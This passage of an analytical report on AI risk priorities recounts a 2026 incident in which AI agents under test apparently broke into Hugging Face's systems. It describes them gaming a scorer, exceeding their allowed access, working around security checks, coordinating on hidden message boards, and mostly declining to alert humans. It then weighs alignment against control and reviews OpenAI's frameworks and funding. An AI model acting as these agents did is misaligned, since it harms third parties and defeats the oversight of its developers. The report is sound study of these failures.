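Structural harms rarely come with a limit like that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies a similar approach to gradual loss of control, which it classes as unintentional. In its pathway, capable AI is widely adopted and displaces people from paid work, and people without wages eventually cannot afford basic needs. The pathway helps show where a government could step in, for instance by managing how companies introduce AI or by making sure people's needs are met. But it gives no probability for any step,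 and as a simple chain it leaves out the feedback between institutions that most worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could show whether such a process has begun, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. A government could start collecting these figures now. Deciding what level of each should prompt action would be harder because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people.

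## AI systems that attack without a human attacker

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, although nobody had asked them to. The case falls between misuse and accident because no person chose the target, but the agents, unlike a faulty software update, looked for weaknesses and tried another approach when one failed.

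### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an AI agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards on the models its customers use, to measure the agents' full abilities.

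Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

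The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted a passing score. Many had already worked out the secret code without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the code, so they looked for ways to fool it. They searched Hugging Face mainly for information about how the program worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the program. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the code, so those that already had it could have passed by submitting it.

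According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production machines, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to a public page. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

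There had been warning signs for two months. Agents had started an earlier message board in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the test and said there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

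OpenAI set the scope of the independent account and could remove confidential details from it, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had far too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This model was one of those involved in the attack, and its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents under review. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the descriptions of motive.

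Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In one case, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners caught it. In a September 2026 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe more OpenAI cases, including agents that communicated through an old wiki and agents that attacked a software repository.

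### An adversary, a faulty product or one cause among many

How a planner classified such agents in early 2026 would have affected what they funded. The spending and effects in the table are inferences made with hindsight.

| The agent as | What a planner might have funded | What it might have done in July |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary with goals | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, agreed warning signs, and research on what training teaches models to pursue | Raised an alarm before the break-in |
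| A product that failed | Repairs to broken test tasks, training in when to stop, and customer safeguards on internal tests | Given the agents less reason to look for another way to pass |
| One of many causes that can exploit a weakness | Searches for exposed passwords, tighter limits on accounts, and better separation of systems at companies like Hugging Face | Slowed or stopped the agents once they reached the internet |

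Planners already had access to published work that treated AI systems as adversaries. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed a set of warning signs in February. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, the framework has five levels of severity, which should help policymakers decide when to pause and intervene.

Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI was not running monitors on these tests, but it estimates that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A planner who imagined a scheming enemy might also have watched for the wrong signs. The message board in May began with an agent asking for a missing file, and Wijk and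 colleagues found little reasoning about hiding from people.

The product view explains much of what prompted the agents' attacks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard customer instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. However, a company that also ran a hundred times as many agents would still expect about as many attempts as before. Product safety also tends to focus on customers, but the main victim here was another company, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never sold.

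A planner who treats the agents as one cause among many does not have to decide what they are. The passwords they used to get started were publicly available online, so a thief could have used them too. OpenAI expects criminals to direct groups of agents deliberately, and the same defences would help against those attacks. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, so prompt patching would not have kept them out. A planner in early 2026 would also have had little reason to protect Hugging Face ahead of thousands of other companies.

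### Adapting without intending harm

The right way to divide a budget depends on whether a danger responds to defences, as these agents did. In early July, OpenAI blocked the weakness they had been using and wiped their message board. By 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents had regained internet access and started a new board. They also worked around automated security checks at both companies. Wijk and colleagues describe these efforts as "fairly myopic", because the agents dealt with whatever blocked their next step.

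An agent can adapt in this way without intending to harm anyone, as long as it has a goal, feedback on what has failed and enough attempts. Suppose a test environment has ten weaknesses, each of which would let an agent out 30% of the time (the numbers are invented). A random fault hits one of the ten, while a persistent agent tries all that remain.

| Weaknesses left after repairs | Chance of escape from a random fault | Chance of escape by a persistent agent |
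|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 97% |
| 5 | 15% | 83% |
| 1 | 3% | 30% |

Repairing half of the weaknesses halves the risk from a fault but does little to reduce the risk from the agent. To protect against the agent, the defender has to repair nearly all of the weaknesses or add a separate barrier that still works when the other defences fail.

Communication between agents makes the problem worse. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. If they cannot communicate, about one will escape on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds and all the others can follow, so an average of about 840 escape. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore valuable even if it doesn't prevent the first escape.

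The agents' choice of target seems to have depended much less on defences. They went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material about their test there, and one had already searched an application on another company's platform for the same reason. Nothing in the reports suggests that they compared Hugging Face's security with a bank's. If Hugging Face had been more secure, they might have gone to another site with test material, but probably not to a hospital.

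A planner could therefore treat the ways out of a test environment as a strategic risk and the choice of outside victim as closer to a chance risk. The planner would then protect every way out and, among outside organisations, concentrate on those connected with the agents' tasks. This division would stop working if agents began to seek something many organisations have, such as money or computing power, because they could then pick the easiest target.

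Developers can run the same model thousands of times and count how often it attacks, with and without a safeguard, which they can't do with criminal gangs. But a model that reasons about how it is being scored, as these models did, may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Intent still matters for predicting what agents will do next, and the evidence on it is mixed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." However, many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and most of those carried on. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did so.

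### The alignment reading and the security reading

Alignment means changing a model itself, usually through training, to make it less likely to act harmfully. Control means using outside measures, such as isolation or monitoring, to limit what the model can do. Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as an alignment failure, while many security practitioners see it mainly as a failure to take ordinary precautions.

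Paul Christiano made the alignment case in the 2026 Hinton Lectures. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In the version he published with Wiblin, he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

OpenAI's review of its training supports part of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases rose sharply. This evidence comes from OpenAI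 alone, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover training.

Security practitioners point to precautions OpenAI did not take. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

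Narayanan and Kapoor side mostly with the practitioners. They call the incidents "primarily a security story" and argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they do not think old security methods are enough for AI agents, and they want more research on control as agents improve. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

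The two sides disagree less than they appear to. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. In the Breakthrough Journal, writers who doubt that AI threatens human existence see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But they also say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, which is close to Christiano's explanation of the behaviour.

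The agents tried to break in because of poor alignment and succeeded because of poor security. If 10% of agents attempt a break-in and half of the attempts succeed, 5% of agents break in. Halving either figure reduces that to 2.5%, so it is better to fund whichever reduction costs less. Narayanan and Kapoor think additional money would do more good if spent on control, because companies have neglected methods that already exist. They could be right even if training is the deeper cause. Control's advantage would shrink once companies had adopted the cheap methods.

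### More capable agents

The readings differ most in their predictions. Christiano says the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take control. He thinks an out-of-control group of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 and might succeed, but says he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases to base a probability on. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicts that agents might next seize energy or computing power, or recruit people to help them.

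The Hugging Face records give these predictions some support. Of the 100 agents in the automated analysis, 66 showed a broader interest in passwords or shared systems, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. But when one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), even though the agents had already hacked into several systems.

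Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while the harm is still small. They think the incident supports this view, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with more capable agents if companies invest in it. However, companies may not act on early warnings in time. OpenAI had signs from May onwards, but the alert that led it to the attack on Hugging Face came six days after the attack had ended, and concerned OpenAI's own systems.

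The Breakthrough Journal article adds that every high-profile incident has involved models under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is a fair point about ordinary use, but the models under test broke into real organisations.

Future incidents could help settle the dispute. If agents escape from environments with full isolation and monitoring, known precautions are not enough, but escapes only where those precautions are missing would support the security reading. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping. If the retrained models also do this on unfamiliar tasks, the July behaviour will look more like a fault that developers can fix. If they appear to stop cheating but investigators find that they are hiding it, Christiano's account will look stronger.

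Some of the evidence could come from the July incident itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer several questions after such incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. The investigation that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI did not cover any of these three questions.

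## How governments, AI companies and funders choose their priorities

Organisations that work on AI risk rarely describe their method as threat-based or vulnerability-based. They publish criteria, lists of risks and statements of their remit, which help determine where staff and money go. The main lists in use in 2026 start from what an attacker could do with an AI model, or from what a model could do by itself. Discussion of who would be hurt usually comes later, if at all.

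### OpenAI's five criteria

One of the most explicit selection rules is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April of that year. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from advanced AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of a model can closely track its potential to cause the harm.
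3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: the same actor could not already do it at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of the three areas that qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. At the Critical level, it could create an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases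 a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

OpenAI's approach is largely threat-based. It describes an actor, works out what AI would add to that actor's abilities, and plans safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. Self-improvement fits less well, because AI research could accelerate until people can no longer oversee it, even without an attacker. Exposure plays little part in the rule. Only the fifth criterion touches on society's capacity to cope, since it depends on whether anyone could repair the damage.

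The table applies the criteria to four harms without an attacker. The judgements are inferences from the rule, not OpenAI's own.

| Harm | Criterion it would probably fail |
|---|---|
| A triage tool misjudges second-language speakers | Severe, unless a great many hospitals use the tool |
| Software replaces clerks | Instantaneous or irremediable, since the losses build up over years and governments can help |
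| Developers cut safety testing to compete | Measurable, since testing one model cannot reveal it |
| People gradually lose influence over institutions | Measurable, although the harm might well be irremediable |

The five compulsory tests make the rule strict. A risk with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would pass all five only about 33% of the time. Even a very severe risk fails if it cannot be measured well. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the rule covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "Research Categories", for which it develops threat models and tests. The list includes an AI system's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, deliberate underperformance in tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons, but no social or economic harms.

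The previous version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in 2025, explaining that its risks did not meet the criteria for tracking and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would address them through its usage rules, investigations of influence operations and support for state laws on labelling AI content. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agrees that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI must still do its share.

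Competition between companies can change how much protection OpenAI requires, although it is not on either list. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit the damage, but companies still have an incentive to relax their safeguards when a competitor does. If several companies each promised only to be slightly more protective than the least careful one, that company would largely set the standard for all of them.

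### A second list, written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, contains another list of risks. It explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

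The EU code, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess these four risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which under the EU's AI Act can include large-scale effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. Another developer's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025) covers the same four risks and includes a search for additional ones specific to each model. Widespread discrimination could therefore qualify, but only if the developer notices the risk and classifies it as systemic. OpenAI's framework currently names only the four.

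The law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment a year after the company removed it. The change is smaller in practice than it appears. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it. It argues that for many manipulation harms, such as influence operations, monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also stressed that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

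The newer framework has a much lower bar for severity. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. This single-incident rule can miss harms that are just as deadly but spread out. If a faulty triage tool contributed to one death a year at each of 200 hospitals, the yearly total would be four times the 50-death figure, but no single incident would come near it.

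### The rewrite after Astra

OpenAI decided to revise its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. That would change how OpenAI protects against the risks on its list, but the statement does not mention new criteria for adding risks to the list.

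In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 post that introduced the five criteria.

OpenAI's tracked risk categories seem to shape its staffing too. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and pointed to its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improvement. Whether or not the team was dissolved, these roles match the three tracked categories. OpenAI's statement mentioned no leader for manipulation or for effects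 on employment.

More recently, the company has paid more attention to loss of human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a starting point for shared safety standards and support limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also argue that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, whereas the Delphi panel rated competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks.

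### The UK and US institutes

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a criminal misuse team in the institute to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

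This remit is threat-based, with an explicit exclusion, because the government wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks. But the institute's work is broader than its new name suggests. It has continued to study how AI systems might escape human control, which may happen without any criminal being involved, and has funded research on AI's wider effects on society.

The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre is the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden access and malign foreign influence in AI systems from adversary countries. In the second of these tasks, the government starts from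 a particular class of adversary as well as a type of attack.

The word "demonstrable" narrows the remit much as "measurable" narrows OpenAI's rule. Testing a model can demonstrate that it writes working attack code, but not that employers will use it to replace clerks, because that depends on thousands of employers' decisions. The remit does not expressly exclude employment or discrimination, but neither appears among its examples.

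### Where the money goes

Nobody publishes a complete breakdown of AI safety spending by type of harm, and Manifund's figures are totals by funder. Information on individual programmes is more detailed but patchy.

Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical research in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project that July with more than £15 million. The institute's earlier programme on systemic safety, which covers the resilience of the settings where people use AI, had £8.5 million. By these figures, the institute put nearly twice as much into alignment, though the two sums come from different years and cover different periods.

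Work on harms without an attacker also gets funding, but often from different funders. In October 2025 a group of foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment to work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. An even split would give labour $20 million a year, although the foundations have not promised one. Counting only grants from funders that identify with AI safety would miss this money and make work on AI and employment look almost unfunded.

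Spending inside AI companies is even harder to see. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. If running those models cost $50 million, monitoring them would add about $10 million, a quarter of the Coefficient Giving call. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, and grant databases do not record the cost of these delays. These measures deal with unauthorised access and misaligned models. They are evidence of what the company focused on in 2026, but the monitoring cannot be included in a total of safety spending because OpenAI has not disclosed what the models cost to run.

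The labels overlap, which makes spending harder to compare. A grant to screen orders for synthetic DNA could count as work on misuse, biosecurity or resilience. The OpenAI Foundation has a team for AI resilience, but resilience can mean cyber defence or help for displaced workers. Suppose a funder gives $10 million for "resilience", with $7 million for hospitals' defences against hackers and $3 million for drills that help staff through any outage. An analyst who sorts by label would record all $10 million as resilience, while one who sorts by the harm the money is meant to prevent would put $7 million under security.

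### Ranking research and policies instead of harms

Some organisations rank possible work directly. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Rating both brings the survey closer to estimating marginal risk reduction than the Delphi study. The highest-ranked areas included forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and testing models for deception.

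Those priorities closely match the official lists, but they are weak evidence that the lists are right. The survey covered reliability and security, so it offers no comparison with research on employment. It also had few respondents for the number of areas. If each specialist had rated 20 areas, an average area would have received about ten ratings, too few to distinguish areas ranked close together.

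In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues address AI that automates AI research and accept only policies that meet five criteria. A policy should target activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, barely slow the spread of existing AI, be cheap or useful even if the danger proves unlikely, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. One of their seven policy areas is technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption.

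The third criterion reduces the need to estimate probabilities. Suppose a policy costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if the danger appeared. The policy is worth adopting if the danger has more than a 5% chance of appearing. If the policy also brings $8 million of benefits whatever happens, its net cost is $2 million and the threshold falls to 1%. The criterion therefore favours measures such as better technical expertise in government, which would be useful under many forecasts. It counts against expensive measures that help with only one danger, even the worst on the list.

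### Does policy favour harms that suit security institutions?

Several writers think the official lists are lopsided. Raman and colleagues warn that company frameworks concentrate on misuse of advanced capabilities at the expense of present harms and slow effects such as the weakening of democratic norms. Their own November 2024 draft had the same emphasis, with thresholds only for malicious use. After workshops and feedback, they added large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. This suggests that the choice of whom to consult affects which risks are listed, though it doesn't show that the wider list is better.

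The technology publication TechTarget argues more directly that cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons get attention first because they fit existing regulatory and national security frameworks, while labour effects and concentration of power have no single point of failure and nobody clearly responsible for them. As evidence, it cites a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who runs technology at an AI governance company and took part in the Delphi study, gave TechTarget an example of a problem that security doesn't prevent. An employer could break the law by letting a model decide whom to hire, even if the model could resist every attack.

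The UK case fits this claim well. An existing institute began working with the Home Office and dropped bias, a subject of little interest to a ministry responsible for policing. OpenAI's choices fit it less well. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to its research list because it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, although these weapons are as clear a security harm as any. It also gave self-improvement its own category, although no traditional security agency is responsible for the speed of AI research.

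Severity explains part of the pattern. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top in the Delphi study, but so did power centralisation, which none of the official lists names as a category. Job losses could also pass OpenAI's severity test. If the 6.1 million US workers whom Manning and Aguirre identified as highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt each lost $40,000 in earnings, the total would be $244 billion. Employers and customers would gain part of that, so the figure overstates the damage to the economy, but the harm might still be severe enough to qualify.

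Measurability explains OpenAI's list better, provided "measurable" is used in the company's narrow sense. Payroll data can track young workers' employment month by month, and nobody can track bioterrorism that closely. But these data describe the world after a model's release, while OpenAI's second criterion calls for tests that show the model's capability. Harms that depend on how people adopt a model tend not to meet that criterion, however good the statistics are. OpenAI chose this criterion and could change it, and it has already accepted monitoring after release as the main approach to manipulation.

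An organisation may also leave out a harm that it has no power to address. OpenAI can make a model refuse to help with a weapon but cannot extend unemployment benefits. In the EU, the code of practice is only one part of the law, and the AI Act has separate rules for AI in hiring, credit and education. A harm missing from one list is not necessarily being neglected. If a government spent £100 million on AI misuse through a security institute and £300 million on discrimination and employment through other agencies, an analyst who looked only at the institute would conclude that the whole budget goes to security, when the true share is a quarter. Lack of power is a weaker defence when a company leaves out bias in its own models, because the company can test for that bias and reduce it.

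The available evidence suggests that security institutions had the most influence on the UK's choice of priorities, and that testing before release had the most influence on OpenAI's. The two influences can reinforce each other, because security agencies pay for tests of the dangers they already handle, and a harm with good tests is easier to put on the next list of priorities. Future decisions could help show how much each one matters.

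| If the main reason is | Then one would expect |
|---|---|
| Fit with security institutions | A body that moves to a security ministry drops other harms, even when evidence about those harms has not changed |
| Severity | Power centralisation joins the official lists if experts continue to rate it close to weapons and cyberattacks |
| Ease of measurement | OpenAI tracks persuasion again once it has a reliable test, provided that the harm meets the other criteria |
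| Powers of the body | Employment and equality agencies have AI staff and budgets in proportion to the harms left to them |

The last of these is the easiest to check now. A government could list every agency's spending on AI by the harm it addresses, using one rule to classify grants that serve several purposes. If the employment and equality agencies had almost no staff working on AI, it would be hard to argue that the security institutes had left those harms to other agencies.
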